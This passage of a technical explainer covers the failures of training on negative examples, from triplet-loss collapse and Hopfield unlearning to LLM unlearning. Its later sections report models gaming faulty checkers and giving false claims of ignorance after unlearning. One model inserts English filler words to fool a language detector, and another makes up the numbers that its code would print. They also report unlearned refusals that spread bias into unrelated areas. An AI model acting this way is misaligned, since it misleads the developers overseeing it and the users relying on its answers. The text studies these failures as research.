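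L_triplet = max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + 0.2)

The loss is zero once the squared distance from *a* to the stranger's photograph is at least 0.2 greater than the squared distance from *a* to the other photograph of the same person. Most random triplets soon meet this condition and no longer affect training, so the system searches each batch of about 1,800 photographs for difficult triplets.

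The hardest negative is the stranger whose vector is closest to that of a. Schroff and colleagues found that using it as n can make the model collapse early in training, so that it gives every face the same output. They recommend semi-hard negatives, which are farther from a than p is, but by less than the margin of 0.2.

An example with invented distances shows why this helps:

| Choice of stranger | Squared distance from a to p | Squared distance from a to n | Loss now | Loss if all faces had the same vector |
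|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Semi-hard | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

If all faces have the same vector, both distances are zero and the loss is 0.2. An untrained encoder often places some stranger closer to the anchor a than the positive p is, so the loss on the hardest triplets is above 0.2 and collapsing would lower it. The loss on semi-hard triplets is always below 0.2, so collapsing would raise it. This compares only the start and end of a collapse, but it explains why the risk is greatest early in training, when the encoder cannot yet tell people apart.

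### Negatives that should have been matches

The hardest negatives also include a disproportionate number of labelling mistakes. If a dataset lists two photographs of one person under different names, a good encoder will place them close together, and a search for hard negatives will select them as a negative pair. Schroff and colleagues searched within batches partly because mislabelled and poor-quality photographs might dominate a search of the whole dataset.

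Such false negatives are common when training search engines, where an encoder must learn to place a query close to the documents that answer it. People usually label only a few relevant documents for each query, so training treats many other relevant ones as unrelated. According to *ARHN* (2026), repeated training on these false negatives produces conflicting gradients, pushes queries away from relevant text, and makes training less stable.

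Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *U-MARVEL*, measured the damage with a 7-billion-parameter model that searches collections of text and images. They compared random negatives with hard ones, which they chose by ranking all candidates by similarity to the query. The score is the average share of queries for which the model put a correct result among its first five or ten:

| Negatives used in training | Score |
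|---|---|
| Random | 60.6 |
| Only the hardest | training failed |
| Random plus the hardest | 57.4 |
| Random plus the hardest, without those above a similarity of 0.7 | 61.7 |

The researchers suspect that training collapsed because it forced the model to push away valid results. The improvement from filtering fits this explanation but does not prove it, since the filter also removes correctly labelled negatives that are very hard. They later continued training the best of these models on 50 hard negatives per query. Training remained stable, and the model's score rose to 62.2. They credit the model's better starting point and the larger number of negatives, which would dilute the mislabelled ones. As with FaceNet, hard negatives were less dangerous once the encoder was good.

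*Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which describes a family of search models, sets the limit relative to the correct document's similarity to the query. Training uses a negative only if its similarity is below 95% of that value. If the correct document has a similarity of 0.80, training excludes any negative at 0.76 or above. The rule resembles semi-hard selection but has no lower limit on similarity.

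### Vectors that use too few dimensions

A milder failure is dimensional collapse, in which inputs still receive different vectors but the vectors vary in only a few directions. An encoder with 128 outputs might use only ten dimensions. Researchers detect this by measuring how much the vectors vary along each independent direction.

Wang and Isola also trained encoders with fewer output dimensions, and their results suggest how much collapse could reduce accuracy. With equal weights on alignment and uniformity, accuracy on STL-10 was 29% with two dimensions, 41% with three, 70% with 16 and 81% with 128. These encoders had few dimensions by design, but an encoder that collapses to a few dimensions also has less room to spread out its representations.

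Repulsion that is too strong can cause collapse. Li, Nguyen and Pimentel-Alarcón (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes*, simulated 50 random points in 50 dimensions. Each point stood for a matching pair that had already merged, so only repulsion remained. The points spread out with learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1, but collapsed onto a single line with a learning rate of 1.

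The cause was overshooting. Each point moves away from the others, which mostly means away from their average position. If the steps are too large, all the points jump past the centre and bunch together on the far side. Once all the vectors lie on one line, the gradient is zero and training cannot separate them. The researchers calculate that a learning rate of half the constant τ in the contrastive loss, or 0.05 in this simulation, best limits the movement of the average. Their formula gives only an upper limit on that movement, so it does not prove that a higher rate must lead to collapse.

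Their remedy gives each class its own fixed direction, at right angles to all the others, and pulls labelled examples towards it. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, this method reached 74.3% accuracy with labels for a tenth of the images. A standard contrastive method that uses labels reached 59.5%, but the best competing method reached 73.5%, so most of the gain over the standard method was possible without this remedy.

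Dimensional collapse remains a problem in current work. *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports that replacing fixed vectors with probability distributions nearly doubled the number of dominant dimensions on CIFAR-100. Developers usually attach extra layers, called a projector, to an encoder during training and then discard them. *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) finds that an encoder trained without these layers collapses less if developers restrict only the weights of its last layer.

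### Raising the energy of a model's own samples

Energy-based models learn to generate data with a similar combination of pull and push. The model gives every possible input x a number E(x), called its energy, and low energy means high probability:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

where Z is the total of exp(−E) over all possible inputs. This is the softmax function with −E as the logit. For images, Z is far too large a sum to compute, so training estimates its effect by drawing samples from the model.

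Du and Mordatch (2019), in *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, produce these samples by starting from random noise or an earlier sample. They then change the image in many small steps that lower its energy, adding a little noise each time. Each training step lowers the quantity

average E(data) − average E(samples)

Energy-based training lowers the energy of real images (the positive phase) and raises the energy of the model's own samples (the negative phase). When the samples match the data, the two phases cancel and the model stops changing.

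Without the positive phase, the model has nothing to match. The earlier four-answer example shows the result if each answer's energy is the negative logarithm of its starting probability. With a step size of 1, the negative phase raises each answer's energy by the answer's current probability, on average over many samples:

| Answer | Energy at start | Probability at start | Energy after 10 steps | Probability after 10 steps |
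|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (unwanted) | 0.69 | 0.50 | 4.34 | 0.291 |
| B (good) | 1.20 | 0.30 | 4.35 | 0.289 |
| C (mediocre) | 1.66 | 0.19 | 4.36 | 0.285 |
| D (gibberish) | 4.61 | 0.01 | 5.11 | 0.135 |

The most likely answers lose the most probability because the model samples them most often. This is the opposite of the squeezing effect. All four probabilities move towards 0.25, so gibberish becomes as likely as a good answer. An even distribution would be far worse for a model of images, since nearly all arrangements of pixels look like static.

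Even after the probabilities stop changing, every energy keeps rising by 0.25 per step indefinitely. The loss keeps improving, but the model's behaviour no longer changes, because a constant added to every energy cancels in Z and leaves the probabilities the same.

Restoring the positive phase gives the model a target but does not fix the overall level of the energies. As in DPO, the loss depends only on a difference. Du and Mordatch found that the difference between real images and samples stayed steady while the energies themselves fluctuated to values too extreme for reliable computation. They therefore added a small penalty on the size of the energies, which *M-EBM* (2023) writes as

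α (E(data)² + E(samples)²)

averaged over the batch, where α is a small positive constant. For one real image and one sample whose energies can change freely, the combined loss is lowest at −1/(2α) for the real image and +1/(2α) for the sample. The gap can therefore no longer grow without limit.

The penalty would also stabilise training with the negative phase alone, but as with the uniformity loss, limiting the values would not help the model learn what to produce. In the four-answer example, every energy would settle at 1/(2α), and all four answers would still be equally likely.

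Du and Mordatch also limit how sharply the energy can change between similar images, which stabilizes the sampling that the negative phase depends on. However, *M-EBM* notes that the penalty conflicts with training one network both to classify images and to model their energy. The penalty pushes the network's logits towards each other, while classification needs the correct one to stand out. The paper therefore gives the energy its own output layer.

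### Unlearning in Hopfield networks

Researchers tried a negative phase on its own, called "unlearning", as early as 1983. That year, Francis Crick and Graeme Mitchison proposed in *Nature* that dreaming sleep helps the brain remove unwanted associations. In the same issue, Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer, who had developed the idea independently, reported in *'Unlearning' has a stabilizing effect in collective memories* (1983) that a similar process improved the memory of a simulated network.

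A Hopfield network consists of simple units, each with a value μ of +1 or −1, and a connection of strength T_ij between every two units i and j. Each unit repeatedly switches to match the sign of its total input until nothing changes any more. As it does so, the network's energy falls:

E = −Σ T_ij μ_i μ_j, over all pairs of different units

To store a pattern μ as a memory, the network adds μ_i μ_j to the connection between units i and j, which lowers the pattern's energy. If the network later starts from part of the pattern, it usually settles into the whole.

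Storing several memories in a network creates false ones. In an example from Hopfield and colleagues, a network that stores "Walter, white", "Walter, black" and "Harold, grey" may also settle into "Walter, grey", because grey resembles black and white equally. Some real memories are also easier to reach than others, because many more random starting states lead to them.

Unlearning starts the network in a random state, lets it settle into some final state μᶠ, and then weakens that state slightly:

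ΔT_ij = −ε μᶠ_i μᶠ_j

This is the storage rule with its sign reversed, multiplied by a small factor ε (0.01 in the experiment). It raises the energy of whatever state the network has just reached, as the negative phase does in an energy-based model. The positive phase came earlier, when the network stored its memories.

In a network of 32 units with five memories, the most accessible memory at first attracted three times as many random starts as the least accessible. Unlearning reduced this ratio to 1.4, and the network also settled into false memories much less often. The most accessible states come up most often, so unlearning weakens them the most and makes the real memories more equally accessible. It affects false memories more than real ones because they typically start out less stable.

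The rule does not distinguish real memories from other states, so its benefit depends on how often it is applied. With ε = 0.01, unlearning a memory 100 times exactly cancels the connections that stored it. Hopfield and colleagues warned that too much unlearning destroys the stored memories.

In *Eigenvector dreaming*, Benedetti, Carillo and colleagues (2023) varied the amount of unlearning in simulated networks of 400 units and measured the stability of each network's least stable memory. This stability rose with unlearning, kept rising after every memory had become perfectly stable, then peaked and fell until some memories were unstable again. The networks recalled memories best from incomplete starting patterns when all the memories had just become stable, well before the peak. Further unlearning made recall worse even while stability was still rising.

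A standard Hopfield network can recall up to about 0.14 memories per unit, with small errors. A suitable amount of unlearning raises this limit to about 0.6 memories per unit, without errors.

Benedetti and colleagues explain both the gain and the loss by how unlearning changes the patterns in the network's connections. It weakens the strongest patterns first, correcting the imbalance between them until they are all about equally strong. Further unlearning weakens them all together. In a simplified version with fewer than 0.5 memories per unit, the theory predicts that every connection eventually reaches zero. In simulations, the steps were too large for the connections to reach exactly zero, and stability oscillated instead.

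Later researchers have questioned the focus on false memories. *Dreams, endocannabinoids and itinerant dynamics in neural networks* notes that better storage rules let a network hold up to two memories per unit without unlearning. It suggests that dreaming instead weakens real memories that have become too strong.

Other methods keep the unlearning but restore the positive phase. The one in *Dreaming neural networks* (2018) weakens false memories and reinforces real ones in the same process. *Analysis of the Hopfield Model Incorporating the Effects of Unlearning* (2026) lists early stopping among the subjects of recent research on such networks, more than 40 years after the first warning about how much unlearning to apply.

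## Fluent outputs that are newly harmful or false

Training can leave a model's language fluent while making its answers offensive, false or unsafe. For example, DPO training on refusals made models refuse fewer unsafe requests. Perplexity usually reveals when a model repeats one word or prints random characters, but perplexity on ordinary text can't detect these changes in its answers, because it measures how well the model predicts other people's text rather than what the model writes. In several of the clearest cases, though, something other than training to avoid bad examples caused the change.

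### A reversed sign at OpenAI

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. People chose the best of four continuations of each passage, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then maximised

R = r − β log( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) )

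where r is the reward model's score for continuation y of passage x, π is the model in training and ρ is the original model. On average, the second term is β times the KL divergence from the original. People judged only the style of the text, and the researchers relied on the KL penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a bug, introduced while reorganising code, that reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". Labellers had been told to treat sexually explicit content as strongly negative, so the reversed reward favoured it, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the passage it was continuing. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the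 problem only after it had finished.

This account is confusing if "the reward" means only r. Reversing r and the KL penalty once each would give −r + β log(π/ρ), which rewards the model for moving away from natural language. The account makes sense if the bug reversed the whole of R, and reversed the KL term once more on its own. The KL term then returns to its original sign, which leaves

−r − β log( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) )

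The forum user Writer gives the same reconstruction in *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, but calls it no more than plausible, since OpenAI never revealed the exact details.

An invented example with β = 0.3 shows why the second reversal mattered. The last three columns give the probabilities that would maximise each version of the objective:

| Continuation | Score r | Original model | Intended objective | Only R reversed | R and KL term reversed |
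|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | +1 | 0.600 | 0.977 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0.399 | 0.023 | 0 | 0.018 |
| Sexually explicit | −3 | 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0 | 0.981 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 10⁻¹² | below 0.001 | 1 | below 0.001 |

When only R is reversed, the KL penalty becomes a bonus for text the original model would be unlikely to write, and gibberish gets the largest bonus. With both reversals, the best policy multiplies each original probability by exp(−r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. This makes explicit text much more likely, but gibberish has such a low original probability that it stays negligible.

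The penalty also allowed a large change in subject matter. In their sentiment experiments, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to keep the KL divergence near 10. A model can stay within that limit while writing only a kind of text that the original model produced once in 22,000 attempts, because the natural logarithm of 22,000 is about 10. If the faulty run used the same setting, the model could have moved from ordinary fiction to explicit fiction while staying well within the limit.

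An anchor can therefore preserve fluency without preserving good behaviour. The KL penalty measured distance from the original GPT-2, which could already write fluent explicit text. The outputs would probably have passed a fluency test, but anyone who read a few samples would have seen the problem. Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any labeller halt a run, as workers at Toyota can stop the production line by pulling a cord.

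The accident is weaker evidence about training a model only to avoid bad examples, because the faulty objective pushed the model towards the text that the reward model scored lowest as well as away from cheerful text. An objective that only penalised cheerful text would not have specifically favoured explicit text over other text that wasn't cheerful.

### Invented answers and false ignorance after unlearning

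Most unlearning losses don't specify what a model should say in place of the unwanted answer, so it may make something up. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026), citing earlier work by Tan and colleagues, reports that aggressive unlearning makes the model less useful, while cautious unlearning lets it fill the gap with fluent new inventions. The earlier work addresses this by training the model to give a safe reply instead, such as "I'm not sure".

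In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) argue that an honest model should stay as useful and honest as before on retained material after unlearning. It should no longer have the forgotten knowledge, and it should admit this consistently, even when someone repeats or rephrases the question. They count it as dishonest for the model to confidently reconstruct the forgotten knowledge, invent a substitute for it, or claim ignorance and then abandon the claim.

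This definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. It is also broader than the everyday meaning of lying, because it includes a model that has failed to forget and still gives the correct answer.

Gu and colleagues tested nine unlearning methods, mainly on the biology questions in WMDP with the model Zephyr-7B. They put about 1,200 questions to each model without answer options and counted how often it declined or said that it did not know. They then asked whether it was really sure that it didn't know. The table shows some of the results:

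| Method | Declined at first | Still declined after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| BLUR | 8.8% | 6.6% |
| RMU, then training on refusals | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

RMU trains a model so that its internal activations on hazardous text match a random direction, and BLUR is a related method. RMU removed the knowledge effectively and did little damage to general ability, but the model's answers hardly ever stated that the knowledge was missing. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its heart risks, the model generated a made-up description. A model trained with NPO answered the same question with repeated, abnormal tokens.

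These figures do not measure how often each method invents an answer. If a model declines 1.4% of questions, its replies to the other 98.6% can include correct answers and nonsense as well as inventions. RMU's inventions are also not clear evidence against training only to avoid bad examples, because RMU trains the activations toward a target, though a meaningless one.

False claims of ignorance were easier to measure. On a second model, with 8 billion parameters, training on refusals raised the share of declined questions from 5.9% to 15.0%, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same subject barely changed, from 71.1% to 70.7%. Training therefore produced more replies claiming ignorance but left nearly all of the knowledge in place. This method trains the model to give a stock reply, so training towards a positive target can produce false statements too.

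Gradient ascent and related methods produced a different kind of false ignorance. Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option to the multiple-choice questions. After NPO, the second model chose it 71.0% of the time. When they replaced it with "I like the weather in California", the model still chose the fifth option 71.1% of the time. The same replacement reduced how often the original model chose that option from 12.1% to 2.4%, so its choices depended on what the option meant. When the researchers shuffled the order of the options, models trained with NPO chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.7%, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

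Much of this is a symptom of collapse. After NPO, Zephyr answered 53 general knowledge questions correctly, down from 1,591, so the damage is obvious. SimNPO is more troubling because Zephyr still answered 1,332 correctly and followed instructions 95% of the time. Yet in the shuffled test, SimNPO models also chose the two options about equally often, at 20.8% and 19.9%. A developer who counted only how often such a model chose "I don't know" could mistake it for an honest one.

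The remedy, ReVa, trains the model to enter the internal state that normally accompanies a refusal. Gu and colleagues took a model that had already been through RMU and asked it 20 unanswerable questions, such as how many neurons a particular private person has. They averaged its activations from just before each reply. They then trained the model further to move its activations on the hazardous text towards this average at one layer, using ordinary Wikipedia text as retained data.

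With ReVa, Zephyr's accuracy on the hazardous multiple-choice questions was 30.6%, compared with 64.7% before unlearning and 25% for guessing. It answered 1,592 general knowledge questions correctly, one more than the original model. Without RMU first, ReVa had almost no effect. Accuracy stayed near 65%, and the model declined only about 2% of questions. Removing the knowledge and training the model to indicate when it lacks that knowledge were evidently separate tasks.

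The improvement did not last through a longer conversation. When questions were reworded over five rounds, the refusal rate fell from 64.0% in the first round to 25.5% in the fifth. ReVa also seldom made the model choose "I don't know" in multiple-choice questions. However, the main follow-up test may exaggerate the instability, because it required a yes or no answer to "Are you really sure you don't know" and counted "no" as abandoning the refusal. A model that is merely uncertain could also reasonably answer "no".

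*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in models that answer questions about images. After gradient ascent or NPO, these models often invent plausible details about a person or produce degenerate text.

Their alternative applies the NPO loss only to the words that carry the forgotten fact, such as a name. At the same time, it trains the model to imitate a frozen copy of itself that is instructed to say the information is unavailable. The copy sometimes starts to complete the forgotten name, so the method removes the name's tokens from the copy's predictions before the model learns from them.

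On questions about invented people, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL received the full 5 points for the quality of its replies about forgotten profiles, compared with less than 0.3 after NPO. Its multiple-choice accuracy on those profiles fell from 49.2% to 1.7%. Chen and colleagues warn that a model which always ranks the right answer last still holds the knowledge, and anyone could recover it by looking for the option it ranks last. A score so far below guessing suggests that this happened here, unless the model declined to choose.

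### Refusals that disappear in other areas

Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can also lead it to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, an unintended effect that researchers call "emergent misalignment". Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) asked in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* whether unlearning could have a similar effect without any harmful examples to imitate.

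They collected a model's own refusals of requests in one area, cybersecurity in one experiment and physical safety in another, and used NPO to make those refusals less likely. They then tested the model in seven areas, using another language model as the judge. The score for bias and toxicity is the share of replies free of the problem, and the score for the other areas is the share of refusals.

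The table gives results from the safety experiment. The final column shows ordinary fine-tuning on answers from an unaligned model, which complied with the requests:

| Model and area tested | Before | Refusals unlearned | Unlearned, with retained refusals | Fine-tuned to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, safety (target) | 94.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 | 25.8 |
| Mistral, cybersecurity | 67.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 | 17.0 |
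| Mistral, bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 | 45.0 |
| Mistral, medical and legal | 45.8 | 16.7 | 26.0 | 30.2 |
| Qwen, safety (target) | 98.0 | 18.3 | 16.1 | 13.2 |
| Qwen, cybersecurity | 93.0 | 13.0 | 55.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen, bias | 100.0 | 62.0 | 70.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen, toxicity | 100.0 | 71.0 | 83.0 | 62.0 |

The fall in bias scores is the clearest new harm, because these questions are requests to judge people by their religion without enough evidence. In one example, a user asked which of two friends, a Buddhist and a Muslim, was a religious extremist. The original Qwen model rejected the label for both. The unlearning training did not penalise fair answers to such questions, but afterwards the model suggested that the Muslim friend might be the stricter one.

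A test of general ability would not have revealed any of this. Mistral's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 59.1 to 58.0, and Qwen's from 71.7 to 71.5. The researchers had selected versions of each model whose scores on part of MMLU had hardly dropped.

The damage depended on which refusals Mushtaq and colleagues removed. Unlearning refusals about cybersecurity lowered Mistral's safety score from 94 to 64 and Qwen's from 98 to 91, but left most other areas nearly unchanged. They found a matching pattern inside the original Mistral model. At an early layer, its representation of cybersecurity mainly resembled its representation of safety, which overlapped with those of all the other areas. These overlaps are a plausible explanation, but with only two experiments to compare, they are not a reliable way to predict which behaviours will change.

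Adding refusals from the other areas and some harmless requests as retained data partly contained the spread. Mistral's cybersecurity score recovered completely, but its bias score regained only 17 of the 57 points it had lost. Qwen recovered a little over half of its loss in cybersecurity and about a fifth in bias.

Fine-tuning the models to comply had similar side effects, so avoidance is not the only possible cause. This fine-tuning damaged Qwen's bias score more than unlearning did, and Mistral's less. Both methods weakened refusals, and a model may rely on much the same internal mechanism to refuse many kinds of request. The experiment shows that unlearning can spread harm without harmful examples, but not that penalties spread it more than positive training does. The models had about 7 billion parameters, and the researchers lacked the computing resources to test larger ones.

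*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) compares unlearning methods that alter a model's activations along a chosen direction. Using a random direction hardly changed refusals. Removing the direction associated with refusal made a model stop refusing harmful requests, while adding it raised Zephyr-7B's refusal score on harmless requests by 28.9 points. Unlearning therefore doesn't necessarily affect refusals, but it can change them greatly if it alters the activations that control them.

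In the safety experiment, Mushtaq and colleagues first tried to unlearn Qwen's refusals by training a small set of added weights. The model began to refuse in computer code, which was odd but not harmful. Asked whether to walk off the side of an apartment block, it wrote a short Python function that returned "False". Asked whether to put a fork in a wall socket, it produced a web page with the error "403 Forbidden". The penalty had made refusals in plain English less likely, so the model gave the same advice in another form. The researchers then trained all of the weights, which made the model comply.

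### When every answer in English counts as wrong

A reinforcement-learning experiment produced a similar change of form. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a checking program with deliberate faults. In one version, a correct answer earned a reward only if an automatic language detector did not class it as English.

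At first, almost no correct answers received a reward. Qwen3-1.7B-Base then learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B learned to insert repetitive English words into its answers, which fooled the detector. Both models eventually improved at arithmetic, but later than they would have with an accurate check.

This training still rewarded the rare correct answers that passed the detector, so it was not pure avoidance. The penalty on English removed the incentive for the old behaviour, while the rewarded answers gave each model something to move towards. The rule did not mention Chinese or repetition.

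Qwen's switch to Chinese is odd, but its sums were still correct, and the switch would mainly be a nuisance to users who read only English. OLMo's answers are a clearer warning for developers. The model learned to satisfy the detector without following the rule against using English, so developers could have mistaken a rising reward for evidence that it had stopped.

Rewarding bad answers did far more damage than rejecting good ones. When Egashira and colleagues rewarded any answer that contained the word "python", Qwen learned to write code and then make up the number it would print. Its answers looked like careful calculations, but it solved only 0.6% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 20.6% before training and 85.6% after training with an accurate check. Qwen still reached 85.2% after training with a check that rejected correct answers containing a common symbol for the start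 of a formula.

How a model avoids a penalty can also determine what happens when the check has a second flaw. In a further test, the researchers kept the rule against English and rewarded any other answer that contained the word "Certainly", right or wrong. Qwen was again only delayed, because answering in Chinese kept it from using the word. OLMo collapsed completely, possibly because its way of avoiding the penalty still allowed it to write English words, including "Certainly".

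## Reference models, retained data and positive targets as anchors

A model can learn from bad examples alone without collapsing if training includes a strong enough KL penalty between it and a reference model, with the two models in the right order. The required strength depends on how often the reference model produces unwanted output. *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, by Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues at Google DeepMind, derives an objective of this kind, and the condition on the penalty's strength follows from it in a few lines.

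### How strong a KL anchor must be

Let ρ be the reference model and π the model in training. Training maximises

J = −(average of log π(y) over rejected answers) − β D(ρ‖π)

where β sets the strength of the anchor. Suppose the rejected answers are samples from the reference model, and that a share Z of its output is unwanted. An unwanted answer y then makes up ρ(y)/Z of the rejected samples. The KL divergence contains the term −Σ ρ(y) log π(y), and its other term is constant. Apart from constants, the objective is therefore a weighted sum of log-probabilities,

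J = Σ c(y) log π(y)

with these coefficients:

- c(y) = βρ(y) for an acceptable answer
- c(y) = ρ(y)(β − 1/Z) for an unwanted answer

The coefficients add up to β − 1.

If any answer has a negative coefficient, J has no maximum, because it rises without limit as that answer's probability approaches zero. With a positive coefficient, J instead falls without limit, so the best policy keeps the answer. The anchor is strong enough to guarantee a maximum when β is at least 1/Z, and the best policy then gives each answer a probability of c(y)/(β − 1). When β is exactly 1/Z, the unwanted answers have zero probability and all the others keep their original proportions.

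In the earlier four-answer example, only A is unwanted, so Z is 0.5 and β must be at least 2:

| Strength of the anchor | A (unwanted) | B (good) | C (mediocre) | D (gibberish) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| β = 4 | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.253 | 0.013 |
| β = 2 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.380 | 0.020 |
| β = 1.5 | 0 | 0.665 | 0.335 | 0 |
| β = 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 4, the coefficients are 1, 1.2, 0.76 and 0.04. They add up to 3, so A keeps a third of the probability. The last two rows have no maximum, and the table shows where many small gradient steps would lead if each logit could change freely.

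Each step changes an answer's logit in proportion to c(y) − (β − 1)π(y). At β = 1.5, c(A) is −0.25, so A's logit falls at every step. B and C settle at the probabilities where their logits rise at the same rate, 0.1175 per unit of step size. D's logit can rise at a rate of no more than 0.015, so D falls behind and its probability approaches zero. This does no harm when D is gibberish, but an excellent answer with a starting probability of 0.01 would be lost too.

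At β = 0.5, the factor β − 1 is negative, so the more likely an answer already is, the more it gains. This is the squeezing effect again, and B ends up with all the probability. In this example, D keeps any probability only if β is above about 1.89, and C only if β is above about 1.12.

The right strength for the KL term differs between prompts. If only 10% of the reference model's answers to a prompt are unwanted, β must be at least 10. If 90% are unwanted, β = 4 is so strong that 87% remain unwanted after training. Abdolmaleki and colleagues derive a separate KL weight for each prompt, but replace these weights with a single β for simplicity.

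### Learning from rejections alone

In most of their experiments, Abdolmaleki and colleagues sampled four outputs at a time and rejected the worse two. Half the samples were therefore unwanted, so the threshold of 1/Z is 2, the same as their default β for training on rejections alone.

With this setting, policies learned to make simulated humanoids stand, walk and run without any training on the accepted actions. When the researchers varied β between 0 and 2, training on rejected actions worked well only when β was above about 1, and this training could collapse quickly without the KL term. β made little difference when training used only accepted actions.

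The four-answer example suggests why the observed limit of 1 is lower than the threshold of 2. Between 1 and 2 the objective has no maximum, but several acceptable answers can remain. The researchers also regularly replaced the reference model with a newer version of the policy, which may have ended each stage before the unbounded part of the objective did much damage.

Gemma 2B, a small language model, also learned from rejections alone when β was high enough. It learned faster from both accepted and rejected answers, but that version was also the quickest to exploit flaws in the reward model. Its reward stayed ahead, but GPT-4's preference for its answers declined later in training. The KL term prevented collapse but did not make the reward more accurate.

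The clearest benefit came from a task in which a robot arm stacks objects. The data consisted of 140,000 recorded attempts, many of them bad. A learned value function labelled the actions in the first 40,000 attempts as better or worse than expected. The table gives the average reward after training on different combinations of data:

| Training signal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Imitating all attempts | 24 |
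| Accepted actions only | 27 |
| Imitation and accepted actions | 26 |
| Imitation and rejected actions | 77 |
| All three | 93 |

Rejections more than tripled the reward from imitation. The researchers built the dataset to make this effect strong, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

The anchor here, D(ρ‖π), is the ordinary training loss on samples from the reference model, apart from a constant. It therefore trains the policy to imitate all the recorded attempts, good and bad, while the rejections cancel the bad part. "Learning from rejections alone" still has a positive target, although nobody has to label good examples.

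### The order of the KL divergence

Reversing the order of the two models removes the guarantee, because an answer that the new model never gives adds nothing to D(π‖ρ). In the four-answer example, eliminating A and keeping the other answers in proportion gives a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69. The anchor then adds at most 0.69β to the loss, while lowering log p can reduce the loss without limit, so no value of β is large enough to restore the guarantee.

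Reinforcement learning from human feedback normally uses this reversed order, which is less dangerous there because the average reward over fresh samples is bounded, unlike log p. But it can still fail to restore a behaviour that has almost disappeared, as Che and colleagues found with models that had stopped answering questions.

Even with its arguments in the right order, a KL term needs an accurate estimate. Computing it exactly for whole answers would require a sum over every possible text. For language models, Abdolmaleki and colleagues instead sample an answer from the reference model and compute the exact divergence at each position from the probabilities of every word in the vocabulary. This also protects next words that the sample does not contain. They had no such probabilities for the robot arm, so they relied on the large number of unlabelled attempts.

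Suppose a developer estimated the anchor in the four-answer example from ten fixed samples, and A appeared four times instead of the expected five. With β = 2, the anchor would contribute +0.8 to A's coefficient and the penalty −1, for a total of −0.2. The objective would again be unbounded as long as training reused those ten samples.

### How much retained data to use

Unlearning methods more often use retained data as the anchor, by adding the ordinary training loss on the retain set. The retained examples usually involve other prompts, so the coefficient of the forgotten answer stays negative and the gradient ascent objective still has no lower bound.

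Zhang and colleagues compared gradient ascent with NPO on a small artificial classification task with 200 examples to forget and 1,000 to retain. They measured how far each model's outputs on the retained examples were from those of a model retrained without the examples to forget. With gradient ascent, this distance kept growing even when training included the retained examples. NPO's updates shrink as the model forgets, and adding the retained examples to its training kept the distance small and eventually stable.

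Training on retained data can improve forgetting as well as general ability if the retain loss has the right weight. Zhang and colleagues used NPO to train a model to forget 10% of the authors in TOFU and varied this weight. Both forget quality and utility improved as the weight rose from 0 to 2. At a weight of 5, utility was even higher, but forget quality had fallen.

Retained examples may preserve the form of an answer while negative preference optimization (NPO) removes the facts. The model then writes a fluent sentence with the wrong details, as a model retrained without the forgotten data would. A large weight on retained data probably makes the model forget too little.

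The best weight also depends on how much the model has to forget. When it had to forget half of the authors, NPO with a standard retain loss reached a forget quality of only about 0.001. Increasing the retain weight to 5 raised forget quality above the 0.05 threshold, with utility above 0.55. A weight of 12 achieved the same for 90% of the authors. A developer without a retrained model for comparison would have trouble finding these values.

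### When forgotten and retained examples overlap

Training on a forget set and a retain set is meant to lower performance on the first without changing performance on the second. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025) shows that this is often impossible because the two sets are statistically related.

Random deletions are the simplest case. A model that has never seen a random forget set should perform about as well on it as on any other new data. For a forget set of size n, the probability that its accuracy on the forget set differs from its test accuracy by ε or more is at most

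2 exp(−2nε²)

If the model normally classifies 94% of new images correctly, the ideal unlearned model should also get about 94% of the deleted images right. With 1,000 deleted images, the chance that the two figures differ by at least five percentage points is no more than 1.3%. Forcing accuracy on the deleted images towards zero makes the model less like one retrained without them.

Patel and Qiu's results in *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining* fit this prediction. They removed a random 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and retrained a classifier on the rest. It misclassified 5.2% of the removed images and 5.7% of the test images.

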